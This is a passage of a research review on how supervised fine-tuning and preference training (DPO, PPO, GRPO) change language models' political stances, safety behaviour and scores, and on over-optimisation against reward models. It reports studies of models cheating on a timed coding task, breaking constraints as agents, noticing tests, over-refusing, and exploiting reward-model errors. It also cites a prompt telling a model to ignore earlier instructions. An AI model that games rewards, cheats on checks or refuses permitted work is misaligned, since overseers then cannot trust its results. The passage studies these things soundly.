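Bhatia and colleagues tested models throughout training to see when the models' values changed and by how much. They started with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran SFT on one of two datasets, and then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO. At each checkpoint the model answered the 550 questions described earlier, which the researchers had adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro reclassified 25,000 answers that GPT-4o had already classified, and their classifications matched 93% of the time.

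The study measured drift magnitude, which is the change in the probability of a stance over a stage of training. If the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose from 0.30 before SFT to 0.68 afterwards, the drift magnitude would be +0.38. The study also measured drift time, which is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

When the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, its neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38. Its drift time was 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change happened in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on the other dataset, Alpaca, raised its neutrality by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

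These differences match the datasets. In WildChat, 72% of the examples that touched on the test topics were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but models trained on them to follow instructions also learn the opinions they contain.

In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals or near-refusals, and the other 38% gave a balanced discussion. A model that became more neutral after training on WildChat may therefore have learned mainly to avoid the question.

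### What ordinary preference pairs change

The researchers then trained these SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They report the following shifts in stance for UltraFeedback:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
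| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Ordinary preference training seems to have moved stances noticeably, but less than SFT did at its strongest. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which understates them. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper gives as an example of SFT changing a model's values. All three methods also reduced neutrality on every topic in the table, which random fluctuation would be unlikely to produce.

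To find out why the effect was not larger, the researchers measured the value gap in each dataset. They classified the stance of the chosen and rejected answers in each relevant pair, giving each answer probabilities for support, neutral and oppose, and calculated the distance between the two sets. If the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the rejected answer has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If one answer were entirely supportive and the other entirely opposed, the distance would be √2, or about 1.41.

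In most pairs in both datasets, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers was very small. They usually differed in length, tone or writing style. A typical pair about immigration might contain two neutral explanations, one clearer than the other. DPO can teach a model to prefer the clearer explanation, but the pair contains no information about whether to support immigration.

### What happens when the answers disagree

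If the small value gap is the reason stances moved so little, pairs with a wide gap should move them further. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with 9,453 prompts from the same two preference datasets. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the experiment and the opposing answer as chosen in the other.

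The table below averages the published shifts over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured.

| SFT model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
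| Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The Alpaca rows don't list a model because the paper reports identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen. At least one set must be wrong, so these results deserve less weight.

DPO could overturn what the model had learned during SFT. On abortion, it raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 with one set of labels and its opposition by 0.90 with the other. Both changes were more than twice as large as the shift towards neutrality on immigration during SFT.

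PPO hardly changed the stances of models trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which discourages departures from the SFT model, and found that weakening the penalty let stances change more. But the Alpaca results suggest the penalty isn't the whole explanation. With the same penalty, PPO raised opposition there by 0.36 on average and by 0.54 on economic policy, more than DPO did.

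One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. A model that nearly always avoids taking a side writes few opposing answers for the reward model to reward, whereas one trained on Alpaca may write more. DPO doesn't have this problem because its preference pairs already contain opposing answers.

The comparison between algorithms is also seriously flawed because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. DPO therefore made much larger updates, which makes it hard to say how much of its lead came from its loss function.

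Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO moved stances less than DPO because its updates become small once the chosen answer leads by the target margin. A larger margin should then have let stances move more. But when they varied the margin, the amount of movement barely changed, so SimPO's smaller learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation.

They also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already leans towards, but only partly instils stances it does not lean towards. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since support rose by 0.44 and opposition by only 0.23, but the Llama results do not, because opposition rose slightly more than support.

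The firmest result comes from comparing ordinary and synthetic preference pairs under the same DPO settings. The Llama model's stances moved by no more than 0.13 in the ordinary runs shown above, but its stance on abortion moved by more than 0.80 with the synthetic pairs. This is strong evidence that DPO on ordinary data changes values little because the two responses in a pair rarely express different values.

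### Gemini with only supervised fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, reports a related result for safety in much larger models. The interpretability team fine-tuned pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through all the later training.

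The team compared the models on five kinds of test:

- ODCV, a published benchmark of whether AI agents break constraints while pursuing a goal.
- Alignment dilemmas, adapted from an automated auditing tool called Petri. Another model judged how often the model being tested made the wrong decision, and how often it realised that it was in a test.
- Safety prompts, which measured both unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful.
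- A coding task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm. A script that the model could not edit measured the time, and a judge counted how often the model cheated.
- A random sample of 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. Automatic raters looked for a range of unwanted behaviours in the models' reasoning and answers.

The team calls the scores of the two kinds of model "remarkably similar" across these tests. It had not expected this, so it plans to focus more of its safety work on SFT. The tests also reflect behaviour that matters in practice more closely than a question about immigration does. But some are noisy, and the team warns that many of the behaviours its raters flagged in user prompts were probably false alarms.

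The team does not claim that the result holds for other companies' models, or even for future versions of Gemini. Its main claim is also slightly weaker than the title, since it attributes most of the safety properties to pretraining and SFT combined. The post has no comparison with the models before SFT, so it doesn't show how much each stage contributed. In the comments, one reader asked about this, and another asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions. Neither question has a published answer.

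This comparison removed all training after SFT, including reinforcement learning, rather than a single stage. If all that training together had little net effect on these tests, preference optimisation probably had little lasting effect on them either.

But a small net effect can result from larger effects at individual stages that offset each other. In Olmo 3.1 Think, reinforcement learning erased the whole chat gain from DPO, so comparing only the SFT model with the finished model would suggest that DPO had done nothing. The published results cannot rule out something similar for Gemini's safety behaviour.

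The SFT answers may also carry the effects of earlier preference training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* notes that once a teacher model has acquired a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier. A company can therefore use reinforcement learning to instil a behaviour in one generation of models and see it appear in the next during SFT.

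Another commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might not be very good. The post doesn't provide enough evidence to settle that, but results from other models show that later stages can make a large difference. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of Olmo 3.1 Think's safety gain, and DPO sharply reduced harmful answers in the experiments by Janiak and colleagues. The SFT data in those experiments did not include the safety examples, so the models still had a lot to learn from DPO, whereas Gemini may have had much less left to learn after SFT.

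### Mixing two groups' opinions

Both studies discussed so far compare stages that used different data, so SFT might have had the larger effect because of how it works, or only because its data contained more opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these explanations in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, where they used different training methods on the same opinions.

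The researchers used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups gave different majority answers. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They then built 11 training sets for each pair, with the share of examples reflecting the first group's opinion rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

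SFT trained the models to imitate the group's majority answer. For DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture determined how often each was the chosen answer. For GRPO, the online reinforcement learning method, the mixture determined how often each answer earned the reward. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers scored each model by counting how often it gave each group's majority answer, ignoring answers that matched neither. A model that gave the Democratic answer to 70 questions and the Republican answer to 30 would have an agreement score of 0.7. A score of 0.5 means the model matched both groups equally often.

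### Do models exaggerate the opinions they learn?

In the first experiment, any stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the model usually reached the last stage without a strong leaning. The researchers then checked whether its final leaning was stronger than the imbalance in that stage's data. If 70% of the examples were Democratic and the agreement score was 0.86, the model had amplified the imbalance by 16 points.

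The table below averages the published results over the three models and three pairs of groups:

| Training | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, every path exaggerated the imbalance on average, though one of the 45 individual results went the other way. A negative figure means the model's leaning was weaker than the imbalance in the data. Training still shifted the models' answers to new questions in the expected direction, but less strongly.

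DPO instilled opinions as strongly as SFT would have when the model started without a leaning and the preference pairs contained those opinions. This counts against the idea that SFT has a special ability to set values.

Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Each training question appeared in 25 wordings. If the labels for each question were 70% Democratic, a model that fitted them perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of about 70%. The score counts only the most probable answer, so this model would be scored as Democratic on every question. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear.

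Amplification largely vanished when the models learned to reason before answering, and their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. Two models trained on the same mixture of opinions can therefore end up with quite different leanings if one picks an answer immediately and the other writes out its reasoning first.

### Can further training remove a leaning?

Liu and colleagues next tested how easily a developer could remove an existing political leaning. They fine-tuned Llama on each of the 11 mixtures of party opinions, which produced models with agreement scores from 0.00 (entirely Republican) to 0.99 (almost entirely Democratic). They then trained each model further with each mixture.

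A second round of SFT removed the leaning from all 11 starting points. In each case, the model reached an even balance when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic opinions. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo.

DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. A strongly Republican model returned to an even balance only when a clear majority of the opinions in the preference data were Democratic, and the stronger the original leaning, the larger that majority had to be. With the right mixture, DPO could restore balance for at least 9 of the 11 starting points in each family.

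Combining DPO and GRPO made leanings harder to remove. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When DPO came last, the counts were 3, 7 and 0.

"Balanced" means something different in the two stages, so this result doesn't prove that DPO is too weak to change values. SFT on a balanced mixture reaches its lowest loss when the model gives the two answers equal probability, whatever probabilities it started with. In a balanced DPO dataset, each answer is the chosen one half the time. Suppose training gives one answer a scaled margin of 1 over the other. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on pairs where that answer is chosen, but rises to 1.31 on pairs where the other is chosen. The average rises to 0.81, so the loss is lowest when training adds no margin.

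DPO measures its margin from the reference model, so a margin of zero means no change from that model. For a balanced set of pairs, the correct solution is therefore to keep the original leaning. The experiment shows that a developer can't neutralise a model by giving DPO equal numbers of opposing preferences, but it doesn't show that DPO fails when it is trained to remove a leaning.

An uneven mixture of preferences can in principle have a large effect. With the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, ideal training on a mixture with about 61% opposing preferences would turn odds of 99 to 1 into even odds, though actual training may have a much smaller effect. The learning rate for SFT was also 40 times that for DPO and GRPO, which made the second round of SFT much more likely to overwrite earlier training.

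GRPO has a different problem with extreme leanings. It compares eight new answers from the model. If all eight pick the same option, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A model that never gives the Democratic answer therefore can't be rewarded for it. A similar problem may explain PPO's weak effect on the WildChat models.

### Leanings that pass from one model to another

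A model can also pick up a leaning from training data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests: MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande (a test of common sense). They then fine-tuned smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these answers.

The students acquired some of their teachers' leanings. Students whose teacher sided with one group agreed with that group more than students whose teacher sided with the opposing group. This gap appeared on all three tests, for all three kinds of student and for every way of training the teacher, even though the teachers had only answered questions on topics like arithmetic. It was smallest when the teacher was trained with SFT and then DPO, and largest when it was trained with SFT and then GRPO.

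This fits Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini's habits were passed on through answers that did not obviously display them. It also makes it harder to credit one stage with a model's values. A leaning that arose during one model's preference training could enter the next model's SFT data, and a researcher who examined only the second model would conclude that SFT had caused it.

### Attitudes to risk in Olmo 3

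A smaller piece of evidence concerns a different kind of disposition. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between options such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would take it, but many people prefer the certain amount.

Six of the models were intermediate Olmo 3 checkpoints, so the researchers could follow attitudes to risk from one training stage to the next. They scored each model's risk preference from its choices, with 1 meaning indifference to risk and lower values meaning caution. When the odds were stated, the 7B Instruct model scored 0.88 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The 7B Think model scored 1.27 after SFT and 1.33 after both later stages.

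The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and had further SFT on shorter answers. That step lowered the score from 1.27 to 0.88, whereas DPO changed it by at most 0.06 in either model. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesise that SFT may be the main source of the difference between the two kinds of model.

This conclusion should remain tentative for now. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and quite different values of the fitted parameters can predict the same choices. As far as the developers describe them, the preference pairs used for DPO had nothing to do with gambling, so there was no particular reason to expect DPO to change how the models handled gambles.

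### Where the studies agree

A fairly simple explanation fits all of these results. Training at any stage can change a model's values if the data favour one position over another, and otherwise mostly leaves them unchanged. SFT datasets frequently favour a position, often by accident, because every example answer either takes a stance or avoids one. Ordinary preference pairs favour a position much less often, because both answers tend to take the same stance.

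This account explains why DPO had little effect with UltraFeedback but a large effect with the synthetic pairs, and why Liu and colleagues found that DPO could instil opinions as strongly as SFT. It also suggests why later training mattered for safety in some models and not in others. Janiak and colleagues used pairs that contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones, after an SFT stage that had taught little about safety. Gemini's later training may have added little to what its SFT data had already taught, but the published description is too brief to check.

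The studies do not show how much of SFT's influence comes from going first. The first round of SFT started from a pretrained model that could barely act as an assistant, and SFT often used a higher learning rate than the later stages. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, its rate was twice DPO's and 40 times PPO's. A fairer test would train on the same opinions in both stages and match the size of the updates.

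Training before SFT also shapes a model's values and behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained models on synthetic documents about how their developer wanted them to behave. Two models could then have different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

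Most of the experiments above would not detect these effects. Before SFT, the pretrained models that Liu and colleagues used picked the first option on at least 94% of the survey questions, regardless of its content. The models may have had leanings from pretraining, but this test could not detect them. In some cases where SFT appears to create a value, it could be making an existing one measurable.

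### What an expressed stance leaves out

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values by the stances it takes in its answers. This makes values measurable, but a stance can change for reasons that have little to do with what the model would favour in other situations. For example, a model that learns to refuse questions about abortion becomes more neutral by this measure. It might still take a side when a user asks it to write a story or advise a patient, which the test would not detect.

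The categories can also be unclear. One of the 11 topics is racism, and the classifier had to label each answer as supporting or opposing it. With the Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO on pairs that favoured the opposing answers raised opposition by 0.15 but also raised support by 0.18. Pairs that favoured the supportive answers lowered support by 0.07. The classifier probably counted some answers that condemned racism as supporting the topic, since the model's attitude to racism is unlikely to have changed this way.

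Survey questions avoid some of this ambiguity but have their own problems. Liu and colleagues treat a group's most common answer as the group's opinion, even though Democrats' and Republicans' answers had similar distributions on many questions. A model that gives the most common Democratic answer to such a question may still be close to the average Republican.

Even a reliable stance says little about how firmly a model holds it. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had been through two stages of training and tried to make them switch sides. One method was a prompt that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Another was further fine-tuning on 40 examples of the other party's answers, and a third was to undo half of the change that the last training stage had made to the model's weights. The table shows how often models that ended up leaning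 Democratic switched to the Republican answer:

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt to switch | 40 opposing examples | Half of the last stage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 29% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 37% | 59% |

All three groups would look Democratic on an ordinary test. The models that had started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Prompts almost never swayed those that had started out Republican, but more than half of these models' answers switched back to Republican when the researchers weakened the last stage of training. Later training had changed what these models said, but much of their earlier leaning could still be recovered from their weights.

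## Do the gains stop growing with more preference training?

If preference training adds little to a model, the developer may simply have stopped too soon. On chat tests, however, training for longer often makes the model worse. Researchers use the word "saturation" for three different problems:

- A plateau with more data: extra preference pairs stop improving the model, even when the developer adjusts the training to suit them.
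- Over-optimisation: further training on the same preferences raises the proxy score while the answers get worse.
- A benchmark ceiling: the model is so close to the maximum score that the test can't register much more improvement.

A developer might respond to the first by getting better labels, to the second by stopping training earlier, and to the third by using a harder test.

### More preference pairs

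Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs while developing Olmo 3 Instruct. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs either had no effect or lowered the scores. Competition maths scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall. The developers therefore advise stopping early and choose the number of pairs by experiment, as they do the learning rate.

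The final mixtures had 200,000 pairs for the Think models and about 260,000 for the Instruct models, so the figure of 75,000 to 100,000 is not a general limit.

These experiments can't show that the extra pairs were uninformative. Olmo 3's developers trained for one pass through the data, so a model trained on twice as many pairs also received about twice as many updates. Its scores may have fallen because it moved too far from the SFT model, even if the later pairs were as useful as the earlier ones.

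*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two effects. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10%, 30%, 50% or all of HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue answers, and retuned each method at each data size. The win rate over the SFT model kept rising well past the halfway point. Accuracy on held-out pairs (how often the model's implied ranking matched the human label) levelled off at about half of the data, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have stopped collecting labels too soon.

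More data can also keep making a side effect worse after the benefit has levelled off. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading arguments. With more preference pairs, the model soon stopped getting better at resisting them, but it kept becoming less willing to accept valid corrections.

### How much is another comparison worth?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra comparisons help as the total grows from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of human annotators. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The large model scored the chosen answers.

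The gains grew slowly but did not stop growing within the range the researchers tested. The best gain they could achieve rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. On that curve, only about a third of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons comes from the last 270,000.

The explanation is that picking the best of more and more random answers brings diminishing returns. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so in the researchers' theoretical model, the comparisons can't identify an answer better than the best of those.

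The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57%. The slow growth persisted when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one, so they have not shown that DPO or PPO would follow the same curve.

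In an older study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found something closer to a true plateau when they trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly and then barely changed. The reward model stayed fixed, so the extra prompts added no information about which answers were better.

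Sampling more answers per prompt did not help much either. Going from 4 answers to 16 raised the average over five tests from 52.3 to 53.0, compared with 50.7 after SFT. A larger reward model raised it to 53.5 with only 4 answers per prompt, which suggests that the accuracy of the reward scores was limiting the gain. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat, 16 answers did clearly worse than fewer, and the smaller reward model did better than the larger one.

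Hou and colleagues also found that larger models benefited less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. A reward model may be less useful for training a model much larger than itself. These results only partly reflect preference training, though, because the reward models were also trained on labels that marked maths and coding answers as right or wrong.

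The quality of the additional prompts matters too. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance. The researchers suggest that good training prompts are scarce, so a larger collection may contain more poor ones.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

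Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard description of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the proxies. Scoring the answers with the gold model showed them when a higher proxy score stopped meaning better answers. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point.

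For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold reward with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and they depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. This β has nothing to do with the β that a developer sets in PPO or DPO.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The formula then gives these gains in true reward:

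| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

Most of the gain comes early. Increasing the KL divergence from 4 to 7.4 adds only 0.05, and continuing to 25 loses more than a quarter of the peak gain. By 64, the model is worse than it was before preference training.

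The peak depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. If a better reward model lowered the fitted β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20, and the gain at the peak would rise from 1.36 to 1.79.

Aouad and colleagues connect this peak to the amount of preference data. In their theory, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units. A developer who collects more labels but keeps the old limit on KL divergence may therefore see a plateau that has little to do with the labels. Raising the limit without collecting more labels risks over-optimisation.

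### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its answers can also get worse with further training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

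Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so longer answers were not the whole cause. *RePO* (2025) filters out some pairs during training and reports that win rates on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 also rose and then fell, peaking at an intermediate amount of filtering.

Repeated passes over one dataset show the effect of optimisation more directly, because the model sees no new pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for a few passes and then dropped. To prevent this drop, the researchers trained several small adapters on separate parts of the data and favoured answers that all of them gave a reasonable probability. This did better than DPO on models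 of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Favouring agreement presumably helps because an answer that only one adapter favours may score highly due to a quirk in that adapter's share of the data.

He and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning in controlled runs on HH-RLHF. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. As DPO moved the model further from its starting point, the model kept getting more accurate at ranking held-out pairs of answers, but the win rate of its own answers against the starting model's peaked and then fell.

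The reinforcement learning run had no such fall. Its reward and win rate rose together over the whole range the researchers tested, perhaps because the reward model kept scoring the model's current answers. At the same small KL divergence from the starting model, however, DPO had the higher win rate, possibly because it learned directly from human labels rather than from a reward model's estimates.

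Reinforcement learning avoided the decline, but its final result on this dataset was no better than DPO's. In the main comparison, judged by GPT-5.2, DPO beat the SFT model 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO. On UltraFeedback, GRPO did better, with a length-controlled win rate of 73.3% compared with 68.7% for DPO. DPO therefore depends more than GRPO on stopping training at the right point, but its best result can be just as good.

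The online methods had a different weakness. When He and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty far enough, the models' implied rankings agreed with held-out human labels less than half the time. They take this as a sign that some of the reward came from exploiting errors in the reward model. That is plausible, but the DPO run showed that accuracy on held-out pairs can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's own answers, so low accuracy doesn't prove that those answers were bad.

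The researchers' own method, Ultra-DPO, combines the two approaches. It continues training on the human pairs while rewarding the model's new answers with the score implied by DPO. With half of the human labels, it beat every other method trained on all of them, so the gain from a fixed dataset depends partly on how the developer uses it. Ultra-DPO can still over-optimise. When the researchers made the penalty on the new answers too weak, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

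### Choosing when to stop

Stopping when the loss on held-out data stops falling, as developers often do in other kinds of training, works badly for DPO. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the Olmo 3 Instruct data and tried many combinations of learning rate and β. They measured each combination's shortfall on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The combination with the lowest held-out loss had an average shortfall of 0.62 on chat tests, and for the smallest model it was the worst combination.

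At 4 billion parameters, DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons against it. The worst combination of settings scored about 295 points below the best, which puts it well below the SFT model. A researcher who tried only a few settings could easily conclude that preference optimisation adds nothing or does harm.

The best learning rate for the same model also depended on the test. It was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat tests and five times as high for tests with fixed answers. This fits the Olmo 3 result, in which chat scores peaked before competition maths scores. The amount of preference training for a general assistant may therefore have to be a compromise between skills.

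Testing the answers is more reliable than watching the loss, and it doesn't require finishing every run. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations across all tests already resembled the final ranking, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using these short runs to narrow down the options. However, they trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

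### Benchmarks with little room left

A gain can also look small because the test is too easy. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 95.6 on MATH after SFT, 95.9 after DPO and 96.2 after the longest run of reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its score on the harder AIME 2025 rose from 66.2 to 70.7 and then to 78.1.

Win rates also compress large improvements. In the Bradley–Terry model, leads of one, two and three points of reward give win rates of 73%, 88% and 95%, so three equal steps in quality appear as gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Elo ratings avoid this because they measure the underlying lead.

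A ceiling can't explain the 32-billion-parameter Think model's small safety gain from DPO, because reinforcement learning later raised the same score by much more.

### Why did reinforcement learning with checks keep improving?

Scores kept rising for much longer in Olmo 3's final stage, which consists mostly of RLVR. When the developers extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, with more passes over the same prompts, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. They stopped because they ran out of computing time, and report that performance "had not yet fully saturated". They also say that training without a KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation.

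One explanation is that checking answers with a program stays accurate as the model changes. A correct maths answer passes however unusual the working, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. But unlike DPO, RLVR also trains on fresh answers from the model, and Olmo 3's developers did not test which difference mattered more.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the judge but used fresh answers in both runs. Their 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly when the true judge scored its answers but barely improved when a learned reward model did, so fresh answers were not enough without accurate scores. This suggests that many plateaus in preference training reflect the quality of the judge, and that a model could often improve further with a better training signal.

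Even accurate checks cover only part of what users want. The longer Olmo 3 run lowered the chat score, even though a language model was scoring answers to chat prompts during training. The model may have over-optimised that judge's score, or it may have lost chat quality as it gained the skills that programs were checking. In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues showed that the second can happen. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Mixing in other tasks, including judged chat, prevented this.

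No program can check whether an answer is tactful or clear. For such qualities, developers will have to keep the judge accurate in other ways, for instance by collecting new human comparisons of the model's answers as training changes them.

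## Does the objective hold the model near its starting point?

PPO and DPO both penalise a model for moving away from its SFT checkpoint, but at the settings developers commonly use, this penalty looks too weak to explain most small gains from preference training. In theory, it can prevent almost any change or let the model change completely, depending on β and on how strongly the reward favours one answer over another. Another possible explanation for the small gains is that SFT has already taught the model nearly everything the preference pairs could teach it.

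### The best model under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. As a sum over all possible answers y, it is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Three steps give the model that maximises it:

1. Take −β outside the sum and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ] ).
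2. The terms in square brackets do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution: π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.
3. Substituting π* turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best model is π* itself.

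An answer's ideal probability is its probability under the SFT model multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The odds of one kind of answer, A, over another, B, therefore change by a factor of exp( (r_A − r_B) / β ).

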